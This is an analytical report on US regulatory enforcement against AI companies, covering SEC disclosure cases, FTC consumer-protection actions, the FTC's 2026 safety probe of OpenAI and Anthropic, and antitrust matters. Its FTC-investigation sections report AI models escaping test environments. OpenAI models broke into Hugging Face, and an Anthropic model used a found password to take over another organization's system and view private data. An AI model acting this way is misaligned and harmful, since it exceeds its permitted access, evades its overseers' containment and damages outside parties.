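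The interview counts as a speech about a priority, the lowest level on the scale from speech to court judgment. "Examining" could mean anything from routine reading of annual reports to formal investigations, which the SEC would not confirm. Woodcock named no company. The statement should raise the chance of a case slightly, since staff know which leads the director wants.

### Share offerings and circular deals

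Woodcock's attention to disclosure matters more now that companies building frontier models are selling shares to the public. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, planned to start trading on Nasdaq on June 12, 2026, and raise $75 billion, according to Cointelegraph. The $75 billion is more than 3,500 times the median sum in the SEC's AI cases. Anthropic was also preparing a public offering that summer.

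Fraud law applies to private companies too, as the Joonko and Nate cases show. A company that goes public must also file a prospectus and regular reports, and keep internal controls to make them reliable. Presto broke rules of this kind. Each report creates a dated record of what the company told investors.

False statements of fact in a prospectus, such as a false figure for current revenue or for how often a product works without human help, are much easier to attack than forecasts. A forecast that demand for AI will triple is not fraud merely because it turns out wrong, if the company honestly believed it. Quinn Emanuel advises AI companies to take particular care with concrete, verifiable numbers.

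Investors are also worried about circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $8 billion in sales, but a reader who doesn't know the source of the money will overestimate the demand for chips. PYMNTS's *SEC's AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) connects the SEC's review with concern about such deals and about spending on data centers.

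Circular deals are legal if companies account for them correctly and disclose the important terms. The SEC would have to show that a company hid something important, probably by working through contracts and accounting records. That would take far longer than comparing Nate's claims with its call center. The SEC has no AI-specific disclosure rule to make this easier. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that earlier staff guidance and an advisory committee's proposal were not Commission rules.

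Investigations of listed companies have taken about three years on average. At that pace, one that opened in October 2026 would end around October 2029, by which time the next president will probably have chosen new leaders for the agency.

### More cases or fewer

The amount of money involved and the number of ordinary investors now exposed to AI shares are reasons to expect more cases. Securities class actions rose 30 percent in the first half of 2026, with AI suits dominating (Randall, 2026, *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026*). Shareholder suits tend to draw SEC investigations even when staff are busy. The SEC paid awards to 65 whistleblowers in fiscal 2026, up from 48 the year before. WilmerHale also mentions two sweeps against advisers over misleading Forms ADV, the type of document in which Delphia first described its AI.

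The SEC's recent record is the basis for expecting fewer AI enforcement actions. Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) found a sustained slowdown in enforcement. Companies or other organizations were the only defendants in 22 percent of actions, a record low. Civil penalties fell from $2.1 billion in fiscal 2024 to $343 million in fiscal 2026. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) notes that all three commissioners belong to the president's party. Brattle's figures end in March 2026, before the new director, Woodcock, arrived, so they can't show whether Woodcock has changed course.

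The kind of violation the SEC now wants to pursue may be the most important evidence for forecasts about large companies. Jones Day (2026) sees the agency focusing on intentional misconduct and moving away from charges that require only negligence or no fault, the kind it brought against Presto. A listed AI company is more likely to make careless disclosures than to forge bank statements, so this change protects large companies more than it protects people like Saniger.

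The two expectations can both be right if they are about different defendants. The SEC will probably keep suing founders and scammers, whose lies are deliberate and easy to prove. Two-thirds of its standalone actions in fiscal 2026 already included charges against at least one person. A case against a large AI company probably depends on bad news that the SEC doesn't control, such as corrected accounts, an insider with documents or a crash in the share price. If AI shares fall sharply, investors will start looking for lies in prospectuses they accepted in 2026.

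## Consumer protection enforcement on AI by the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC protects AI companies' customers as the SEC protects their investors, and most of both agencies' AI cases concern false claims by small firms. The FTC has gone further than the SEC. In 2023 it charged the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over harm that an AI system did to shoppers, and since the summer of 2026 it has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over safety. That investigation is probably the most likely route to a first federal case against a frontier developer, if the FTC can apply its law on deception and unfairness to safety practices.

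### Rite Aid's cameras

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid ran facial recognition cameras in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. When the software matched a shopper's face with a photo in its database, it alerted employees, who might follow the person, search them or call the police. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more common in stores in Black and Asian neighborhoods. Over five days, the system sent more than 900 alerts to over 130 stores for one person's database entry. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

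The FTC announced the case on December 19, 2023, and called Rite Aid's use of the cameras unfair because the company had failed to test their accuracy, keep poor photos out of the database, train its staff properly or track how often the alerts were wrong. The settlement banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and made it delete the photos and any algorithms built from them. Rite Aid, which was already bankrupt, paid no fine.

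The Rite Aid case is the FTC's closest precedent for a case about a developer's safety practices, because the FTC faulted the company for failing to test its facial recognition system. But the FTC had identifiable victims, and Rite Aid was already under a 2010 order about customer data. The case still took 41 months from July 2020, when a Reuters article exposed the cameras. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

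### False claims about AI products

On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced the five actions of Operation AI Comply. Three were against Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, which sold people online stores or training and promised that AI would help them earn an easy income. The FTC alleged that Ascend had taken at least $25 million. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, puts the losses to FBA Machine at more than $15 million. The proposed FBA Machine settlement includes a $15.7 million judgment, part of which the FTC agreed to suspend because the defendants could not pay it.

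The fourth company, DoNotPay, sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the software worked as well as a human lawyer, and the company paid $193,000. The fifth was Rytr, and the FTC later canceled its order against the company.

The FTC continued to bring such cases under its new leadership. Workado claimed that its detector of AI-written text was 98 percent accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was only 53 percent accurate on general text. The company had trained the model mainly on academic writing. Growth Cave sold training for online businesses and promised that AI software would do much of the work. Air AI sold small businesses a conversational AI service with unsupported promises about earnings and, according to the FTC, refund guarantees it did not honor. Its proposed settlement includes an $18 million judgment and a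 ban on selling business opportunities.

Cox Media Group told small businesses that an "Active Listening" tool could hear people's conversations through their smart devices and target ads at them. The FTC alleged that the tool did not listen to anybody, and that Cox was reselling email lists bought from data brokers. Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller marketing firms agreed to pay $25,000 each. The FTC announced the case in May 2026, 29 months after the news site 404 Media first reported on Cox's claims.

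#### Thirteen cases, and probably a few more

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts Cox as the thirteenth AI washing case since 2024. Seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. The law firm finds this notable, although the FTC has long protected business buyers. Businesses may make better witnesses because their contracts and sales figures show what a false promise cost them, while someone who got bad advice from a chatbot may have no record of a loss.

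The FTC brought eight AI cases in the 100 days to January 3, 2025: the five in Operation AI Comply, then actions against Evolv (weapons scanners), IntelliVision (facial recognition) and accessiBe (website software). If DLA Piper's count of 13 includes all eight, the FTC brought only five more in the following sixteen and a half months. At that slower pace, it would bring about two more by early December 2026, for a total of about 15, and the chance of no new cases would be about one in seven. So 13 is best treated as a minimum. The SEC's AI cases slowed similarly over the same period, though Operation AI Comply makes the FTC's earlier pace look unusually fast.

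None of these cases involved a frontier developer, but the FTC does pursue large companies. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), the agency's consumer protection director, cited a $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon over subscriptions, a $100 million settlement with Walmart over drivers' pay, and continuing suits against Uber and Ticketmaster. He said the agency was giving priority to "pocketbook issues". In these cases the FTC could count the money people had lost. A frontier developer that made its subscription hard to cancel would be a more familiar target than one that tested a model badly, so forecasters who ask only about safety could miss a subscription case.

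### Inquiries that have produced no case

In July 2023, The Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand of about 20 pages. Staff asked about false statements ChatGPT made about real people, and about a March 2023 bug that showed some users other people's chat titles and payment details. The FTC has neither brought a case nor announced that it closed the investigation. The White House's 2025 instruction to review investigations begun under the previous administration would have covered this one.

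The FTC's investigation of OpenAI has been public for 41 months, as long as the agency took to charge Rite Aid after the company's facial recognition cameras became news. The lack of public action therefore doesn't prove that the FTC has dropped the investigation, but the delay has made refunds harder to get. Under the slower route to refunds that remains after the *AMG* ruling, the FTC has to start a proceeding within three years of the deceptive act. For anything OpenAI did in March 2023, that period ended in March 2026.

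In January 2025, four days before the change of president, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department over risks that the company's My AI chatbot allegedly posed to young users. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman that month, dissented. No suit has become public.

In September 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC began a market study of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. It sent Section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, asking how they test the chatbots, limit harm to children and earn money from users' attention. The study has not led to a case. In similar studies, the FTC took 12 months to report on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and 45 months to report on social media and video services. At those speeds, a report on companion chatbots would arrive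 between September 2026 and mid-2029.

OpenAI had already received one compulsory demand and one study order without facing charges, so the 2026 investigation may not lead to charges either.

### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to issue a policy statement within 90 days on how the FTC Act applies to AI, including when it overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful output. The FTC published a proposal on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. Deadlines in executive orders are a weak basis for forecasts because even an agency under presidential direction can miss them.

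DiResta explains that the proposal starts from the FTC's view that AI companies sell their systems as tools that give the best output they can, so customers reasonably expect them to aim for accuracy. A company may therefore deceive customers if it secretly distorts the output to serve some other goal. It can avoid this by disclosing that goal prominently enough to change what customers expect, which a line buried in the terms of service would not do. Mistakes alone do not break the law, but a company can break it by misrepresenting how often its system makes them.

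The conflict with state law comes from rules against discrimination by AI. Trump's order named a 2024 Colorado law as one that might force models to give false results. Suppose a developer adjusts an AI system that ranks job applicants so that it does not disadvantage one group. A state might require such an adjustment, while the FTC might call it a hidden distortion.

Under the proposal's disclosure rule, a developer could obey both the state law and the FTC Act by telling the employer about the adjustment. The two would conflict only if a state law required the adjustment and also prevented honest disclosure. A policy statement also can't strike down a state law. A court would have to find that the FTC Act overrides it, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) courts do not have to defer to an agency's reading of its own statute. The proposal may therefore be more effective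 at pressuring companies than at overriding state laws.

In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth", and they want the FTC to withdraw the statement. The FTC could reply that it would be judging a company's promises, not its model's output. That reply is strong when a chatbot secretly favors products whose makers have paid for the recommendation. It is much weaker on a disputed political question, because the FTC would have to decide which answer was accurate before it could say that anyone had suppressed it.

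The statement was still a proposal in late August 2026, and even a final version would only be guidance. But it shows how the agency's leaders think, and its wording could cover some safety measures. For example, a developer that secretly made its model give worse answers about dangerous chemicals would be pursuing an undisclosed goal. Having the model openly refuse would carry less legal risk.

### The investigation of frontier developers

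On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed-off test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More incidents became public over the summer. On September 26, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible security incidents. Florida's attorney general cited the report two days later in a suit against OpenAI.

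The New York Post revealed the FTC's investigation on September 30, and the agency confirmed it the same day. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes it as the first official US regulatory action on AI agents that get out of control. An FTC official said the agency would demand information and testimony from leading developers and from METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

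On October 14, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each was more than 50 pages long, over twice the length of the 2023 demand to OpenAI. They ask for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that a spokesperson confirmed the demands concern potential consumer protection violations but would not say more.

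On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) also reports that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands, though the agency would not name them. No later step had become public by early November.

Anthropic's filings for its share offering may reveal the next development in the investigation before the FTC announces anything, because a company selling shares has to tell buyers about important developments. A change in the investigation could appear in an updated risk section. Anthropic published the prospectus on the day of the testimony demands, and its *S-1/A-1*, an amended version filed on November 2, still left the share price blank.

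#### Did the incidents cause it?

Public alarm over Hugging Face is the obvious explanation for the FTC's investigation if the agency opened it after July 21, but it cannot explain an earlier start.

Walker (2026) writes in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI's disclosure. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, also report that it began before OpenAI's model went rogue. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says only that the agency opened it in the summer. Together, these reports suggest that the investigation began in June or the first three weeks of July.

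In the Reuters account, the FTC official says only that Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the Hugging Face attack and that the attack "increased urgency", which doesn't establish that an investigation was already under way. All these accounts also seem to rest on what FTC officials told reporters in late September, when the agency had a reason to appear ahead of the news. Even if an investigation had been "opened", that may mean little, because staff can begin by reading public documents. The first publicly known demands went out 85 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

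We estimate a 75 percent chance that some kind of investigation existed before July 21. If so, the Hugging Face attack did not start it but very probably made it bigger and faster, just as press coverage enlarged the option backdating investigations.

Even if the investigation started early, public attention may have played a part. The government forced Anthropic to shut off two models on June 12, which put AI danger on front pages weeks before the Hugging Face incident. The FTC was finishing its proposed statement on accuracy at about the same time. The demands for marketing materials and privacy policies are consistent with an investigation that began with ordinary consumer protection questions and later took on the safety incidents, though an agency may ask for such documents in any case.

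#### How long it might take

The FTC confirmed in September 2017 that it was investigating the credit bureau Equifax over a huge data theft, and it settled 22 months later. In March 2018 it confirmed that it was investigating Facebook over data that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained, and it settled 16 months later. At that pace, a case arising from the September 2026 confirmation would come between January and July 2028, under the present administration.

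Equifax and Facebook are both favorable comparisons. Equifax had lost the data of about 147 million people, and Facebook was already under an FTC order, which made the legal theory simpler. Both cases are also famous partly because they ended in large settlements. A well-publicized inquiry can go on for years without one, as the 2023 investigation of OpenAI has.

### Anthropic's complaint of unequal treatment

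Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company lists the FTC inquiry among its disputes with Washington, along with the Pentagon's supply-chain label and the possible return of export controls. Anthropic also says it might face enforcement that similar rivals would not. It does not name Trump, who had mocked its chief executive online in September.

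A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of unfair treatment. Lawyers write the risk sections to protect the company from later investor lawsuits, so they include almost anything that might go wrong. The comparison with OpenAI is better evidence, but it is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI received demands of similar length on the same day. When the FTC confirmed the testimony demands, it named only Anthropic, which Curi reads as support for the company's warning. But the FTC also said that people at other companies had received them.

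Anthropic had also given the FTC reasons to ask questions, even if the agency had no grudge against the company. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes four models that broke out of their test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, after an error left the environment connected to the internet. One early version found a stored password, took control of another organization's system, changed its settings and viewed one person's private data. Anthropic notified those affected and suspended some of its tests.

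The FTC's stated reasons are possible danger to consumers and possible violations of consumer protection law. Ferguson has also said that developers should be liable if they instruct an agent in a cybersecurity test and it then hacks someone. He has said he suspects that AI firms are frightening Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors out. That suspicion would be hard to turn into a consumer protection case, because a warning that scares voters doesn't mislead anyone about a product they are buying. Ferguson also co-chairs the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, so outsiders can't easily distinguish the FTC's reasons from the White House's.

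### Which legal theories could reach safety practices

The FTC could try at least five theories against a frontier developer.

| Theory | What the FTC would have to prove | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|
| Broken safety promise (deception) | The developer made the promise to the public, did not keep it, and the promise mattered to customers | GeoCities, Eli Lilly |
| Unsupported safety claim (deception) | The developer had no reasonable basis for the claim when it made it | DoNotPay, Workado |
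| Hidden danger (unfairness) | The developer knew of a serious risk, and a warning would have been cheap | International Harvester, 1984 |
| Poor testing or containment (unfairness) | The practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that people could not avoid and benefits did not outweigh | Rite Aid |
| Supplying the means of deception | The product was inherently deceptive, or the developer knew or should have known how customers would use it | Cox Media's two suppliers |

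#### Promises and claims

The two deception theories are the easiest to prove. The FTC doesn't need to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was hurt. For an unsupported claim, it doesn't have to show that the claim was false. If a developer advertised a model as safe for children without running any tests with children in mind, the FTC's case would rest mostly on the lack of testing.

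The hard part is showing that the claim is material, meaning that it could affect what customers do. Mufarrige argued that privacy is often a secondary feature of a product, so promises about it may be less likely to matter to buyers than promises about price. A developer could say the same about its testing policy, which few subscribers have read. The FTC could respond with its 1983 policy statement on deception, which treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material. It is debatable whether that covers the risk that a model will hack a stranger rather than hurt its user.

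New promises by AI companies give the FTC more possible grounds for enforcement. On September 29, 2026, the day before the investigation became public, AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves. According to Walker, the rules were close to what the companies were already doing. If a company publicizes the pledge and then breaks it, the FTC could treat the pledge like GeoCities' promise about personal data. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that publishes detailed safety commitments runs a greater risk under these theories than a careless rival that publishes none.

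#### Hidden dangers and careless testing

It is harder for the FTC to show deception when a company stays silent about a risk than when it makes a false claim. International Harvester did not adequately warn farmers that hot fuel could spray from its tractors, and the fuel had burned several people and killed one. In 1984 the FTC decided that this was not deceptive, because the company had made no misleading statement. It found the failure to warn unfair, because the accidents were very rare but severe and a warning cost little. A developer that knew its agents sometimes broke into other systems, and did not tell the businesses using them, would be in a similar position.

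A case about careless testing would not depend on any statement by the company, but its weak point would be showing injury. In the worst episode that Almazora describes, a model viewed one person's private data. That is probably not a substantial injury, so the FTC would have to argue that the practice was likely to cause much worse harm. The Hugging Face attack was larger, but its direct victim was a company, so the FTC would probably build its case around people whose data or accounts the attack had put at risk. Those people would not have to be OpenAI's customers, just as the shoppers in the Rite Aid case were not the buyers of the store's cameras.

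The FTC should find it easy to show that outsiders harmed by a break-in couldn't have avoided the harm. Whether the costs outweigh the benefits depends on which benefits count. In the Wyndham case on data security, the appeals court compared the harm that better security would have prevented with the cost of providing it. A developer would prefer to count all the good its model does. Suppose a developer could save $1 million a year by not checking that its test environments are offline, and skipping the check creates a 2 percent yearly chance of a break-in that costs outsiders $200 million. The expected harm is $4 million a year, so under the court's approach skipping the check looks unfair however useful the model is. In a real case, the two sides would dispute the probability of a break-in.

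The FTC would also have to write an order that a court could enforce. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required reasonable data security without saying which practices to stop. An order to "test models adequately" could fail for the same reason. The FTC would need to name specific steps, but experts still disagree about what good testing of a frontier model involves.

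#### Misuse by customers

The Rytr reversal narrowed the last theory more than the others. The commissioners faulted the complaint for not alleging that the product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know that customers would use it to break the law. DLA Piper points out that the FTC used the theory again in the Cox case, in its traditional form, against two firms that had supplied the misleading sales material themselves. The FTC is therefore unlikely to bring a case against a developer simply because criminals use its chatbot while Ferguson's view prevails.

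Ferguson's objection protects a developer much less when its own model breaks into someone's computer during its own test, because no customer's actions come between the company and the harm. His published views therefore fit a case about an escaped model better than one about misuse, though one might expect the opposite from an agency told not to burden AI innovation.

#### What a case could cost the developer

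A developer would probably pay little directly in a first case, because the slower route to refunds takes two steps. DLA Piper notes that if Cox had not settled, the FTC would have had to win an administrative order and then file a second suit in federal court. Google, Meta and X, which shares an owner with xAI, are already under FTC orders that cover their privacy practices, so a careless AI product could expose them to fines that OpenAI or Anthropic would not face for the same conduct.

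For a company like Anthropic, the requirements of a settlement could matter more than any payment. Curi reports that the company warned investors of significant costs and changes to the design of its models. To seek refunds for customers over conduct in July 2026, the FTC must start a proceeding by July 2029, six months into the next president's term.

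## Competition enforcement on AI

By December 2026, neither the FTC nor the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had publicly charged anyone with monopolizing an AI market. Two European regulators had gone further and ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp.

How long a competition case takes depends mostly on its type. Congress has set deadlines for merger reviews, but cases about a dominant company's conduct have no deadline and take years. The main American case about competitors who share pricing software took longer than a merger review but less time than a dominant-company case.

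### Merger reviews

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which in 2025 applied to deals worth more than $126.4 million, usually requires companies to wait 30 days after notifying the government of a merger before closing it. If the agency reviewing the deal makes a second request for documents, the wait lasts until 30 days after both companies have complied. Compliance often takes months, so the companies control much of the timetable, but the agency must eventually sue, settle or let the deal close.

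Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced in September 2020 that it would buy the chip designer Arm. Fifteen months later the FTC sued to stop the deal, and Nvidia abandoned it two months after that. Nvidia's smaller purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides computing work among AI chips, was announced in April 2024 and closed that December, after a Justice Department review.

The deadline limits how long the government can hold up a deal, but the government can still sue later. The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020 over its purchase of Instagram, which the agency had allowed in 2012.

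### Partnerships that escaped review

The review period starts only when the law requires companies to notify the government. *FTC sends subpoenas to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon amid antitrust concerns* (Nylen, 2024) explained why it had not started for the best-known AI investments. Microsoft did not report the more than $13 billion it put into OpenAI because the investment did not amount to control under US law. OpenAI was also a nonprofit, and the merger law does not require reports of acquisitions of non-corporate entities. Google and Amazon financed Anthropic with convertible notes, which are debt that later turns into shares, and buyers need not report these until they convert.

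On January 25, 2024, the FTC used its Section 6(b) power to study these partnerships. It ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over their agreements and explain who had a say in decisions such as product releases. The companies had 45 days to respond. Rebecca Slaughter, then a commissioner, warned that a study was no substitute for enforcement.

The FTC published the staff report on January 17, 2025, three days before the new president took office. The report described how the cloud companies had gained rights to consult on their partners' decisions and receive sensitive information, and how the developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. Andrew Ferguson dissented from part of the report. No case over the partnerships had followed by December 2026, 35 months after the orders.

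Four days after the report, Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier without a government order. It kept only a right of first refusal on new capacity, so a complaint about exclusivity filed with the report would already have been out of date.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A large company can also get most of what it wants from a startup without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft paid the AI startup Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a license to its models, and hired its chief executive and most of its staff. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August for about $2.7 billion, and Nvidia made one with the chip designer Groq in December 2025 for about $20 billion.

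The notification law covers purchases of shares and assets. Employees who change jobs are not assets, and a license generally counts as one only if it is exclusive. FTC rules disregard any structure a company adopted to avoid notification, so the agency could seek penalties if it proved that purpose. The maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088 a day. At that rate, a year's failure to notify would have cost Microsoft about $19 million, a weak deterrent at 3 percent of what it paid Inflection.

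Reporters learned in mid-2024 that the FTC was examining the Inflection deal and a similar one between Amazon and the startup Adept. In 2025 they learned that the Justice Department was looking at Google's deal with Character.AI, and in January 2026 Ferguson said the FTC would look at such deals more generally. None of this had led to a public complaint by December 2026. The European Commission, the EU's competition enforcer, thought the Inflection deal was a merger but dropped the matter in September 2024, after the EU's top court ruled that national authorities could not refer deals to the Commission if they had no power to review those deals themselves.

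Both kinds of deal remain open to challenge indefinitely, at least in theory. No deadline forces the government to decide, so a forecaster can't predict when it will.

### Google search as a yardstick

The FTC began an antitrust investigation of Google in 2011 and received over 9 million pages of documents, according to the FTC's *Google Press Conference* (2013). On January 3, 2013, 19 months into the investigation by Silicon UK's count, the commissioners voted 5–0 to close the part about whether Google manipulated search results to favor itself. The chairman said "the facts aren't there", according to DW's *Google antitrust probe closed* (2013).

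The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, 93 months after the FTC closed its investigation. The suit challenged the contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. The 93-month gap somewhat overstates the delay, because the FTC had dropped a different claim, about search rankings.

A second suit, over the tools that websites use to sell advertising, went to a faster court in Virginia. The table gives times in months from each complaint.

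| Stage | Search | Advertising technology |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | October 2020 | January 2023 |
| Ruling that Google broke the law | August 2024 (46 months) | April 2025 (27 months) |
| Remedies | December 2025 (62 months) | September 2026 (44 months) |

In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta banned exclusive contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals (US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*). The judgment lasts six years, so a US court order already limits how Google distributes its AI assistant, although the government never brought an AI case.

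Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome or to stop paying for default status. According to Mondaq, generative AI was virtually absent when the case began, but by 2025 it was changing how people searched. Mehta complained that the court had "to gaze into a crystal ball", PBS reported. In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema also declined to break up Google, and instead required its products to work closely with rivals' products (US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026)).

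In the search case, the government asked an appeals court in July 2026 to reverse the decision that let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides asked the court to hear the case as early as December 9, which would be more than six years after the complaint (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

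#### How far the yardstick transfers

An AI monopoly case should take roughly as long in court as earlier monopoly cases, because the procedure and the kind of evidence would be similar. A ruling on whether the company broke the law would take two to four years from the complaint, and remedies would take another year or more.

The seven-year gap before the complaint is a poor guide to the timing of AI cases. In 2013 the agencies had not taken a large technology company to federal court for monopolization since the Microsoft case of 1998, but since 2020 they have brought such suits against Google (twice), Facebook and Amazon. The time from a publicly known investigation to a suit is a better comparison. It was 15 months for Google search, 17 for Facebook and about 51 for Amazon.

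The government also had an easier case against Google than it would have against an AI developer. Google handled about nine in ten American searches, while several AI developers compete closely, so a court would be harder to convince that any of them has a monopoly. The FTC lost its case against Facebook on this point. In November 2025, 59 months after the complaint, a judge ruled that the agency had not proved that the company (by then called Meta) still had a monopoly, partly because TikTok had become a serious competitor in the meantime.

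For this reason, AI competition cases are most likely against companies that dominate an older market and use it to favor their own AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are currently more likely to be complainants than defendants.

### Microsoft, Nvidia and RealPage

#### Microsoft

Bloomberg's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) revealed in November that the FTC was investigating Microsoft, after more than a year of informal interviews with the company's competitors and business partners. The investigation covers cloud computing, software licensing, cybersecurity and AI. Fortune (2025) reported in March that most of the FTC's questions concerned licensing. Redmondmag's *Trump Administration Continues Sweeping FTC Prove into Microsoft* (2025) reported that the FTC also wanted to know whether Microsoft had structured its OpenAI investment to avoid merger review.

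The investigation continued after the change of president. In early 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to at least half a dozen Microsoft competitors, asking about Microsoft's licensing and other practices (Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026)). These demands suggest that staff are collecting evidence for a possible case. No further step had become public by December 2026, 25 months after the investigation became known. That is already longer than the Google and Facebook investigations took, but about half as long as the Amazon investigation.

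If the FTC sued Microsoft in June 2027 and the case moved at the pace of the advertising case, a court would rule on whether Microsoft broke the law in September 2029 and on remedies in February 2031. At the pace of the search case, those rulings would come in April 2031 and August 2032. Either way, the next president's appointees would argue most of the case, and the AI products in the complaint would be several generations old.

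#### Nvidia

In June 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC divided responsibility for investigating the largest AI companies. The Justice Department took Nvidia, and the FTC took Microsoft and OpenAI. That summer, reporters learned that the department was asking whether Nvidia made it hard for customers to switch suppliers and penalized those who also bought rival chips. Nvidia denied in September 2024 that it had received a subpoena.

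No complaint against Nvidia had become public by December 2026, 30 months after the agencies divided the work. There is less evidence of progress in this matter than in the other two American ones. A forecaster should treat it as an expression of interest that may never have become a full investigation. Nvidia's high market share would help the government's case, but a monopoly alone is legal, and customers may prefer Nvidia's chips because they are better.

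China has gone further against Nvidia. In September 2025 its market regulator announced a preliminary finding that the company had broken the conditions of a 2020 merger approval. China and the United States were then in a major dispute over American export controls, so the finding may have had little to do with competition.

#### RealPage

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, a maker of rent-setting software, in August 2024. According to the complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, and its software used the data to recommend rents to all of them. The suit came 22 months after the news organization ProPublica described the practice.

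Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, so the government must show an agreement. Landlords' separate agreements to share private data with the same company meet this requirement, even if the landlords never talk to each other. The same reasoning would apply to any AI product that sets prices for competitors using their pooled private data.

Conventional price-fixing law wouldn't reach software that learns on its own to keep prices high. For example, two airlines might each use an AI agent trained only on public fares. If both agents learned that discounts provoke matching discounts and stopped offering them, passengers would pay more even though nobody had agreed to anything. To challenge this, the Justice Department would have to argue for a broader reading of the Sherman Act, and the FTC would have to rely on its less tested power over unfair methods of competition.

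RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, 15 months after it was sued. It promised to stop using competitors' private data to set rents in real time, and to train its models on that data only once it is at least a year old. It also accepted a court-appointed monitor but paid no penalty. The settlement needed a judge's approval. The Biden administration filed the case and the Trump administration settled it, so enforcement on algorithmic pricing seems less likely to change with the president than most AI enforcement. Both parties also say they want to reduce everyday costs such as rent.

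### WhatsApp and the European fast track

European competition law lets a regulator impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that bind a company during an investigation. To impose them, the European Commission must find an apparent violation and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Meta's rules for WhatsApp have led to two such orders.

In March 2025, Meta built its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. Four months later, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) opened an investigation into whether Meta was imposing the assistant on its users. On October 15, 2025, Meta introduced terms that banned rival general-purpose AI assistants from the interface businesses use to reach WhatsApp users. Existing services had until January 15, 2026 to comply.

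The Italian Competition Authority added Meta's new terms to its case in November. On December 22, a little over two months after Meta introduced the terms, the authority ordered the company to suspend them in Italy. It could act this quickly partly because it already had a case open. Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and told Reuters that AI chatbots had strained systems never designed for them.

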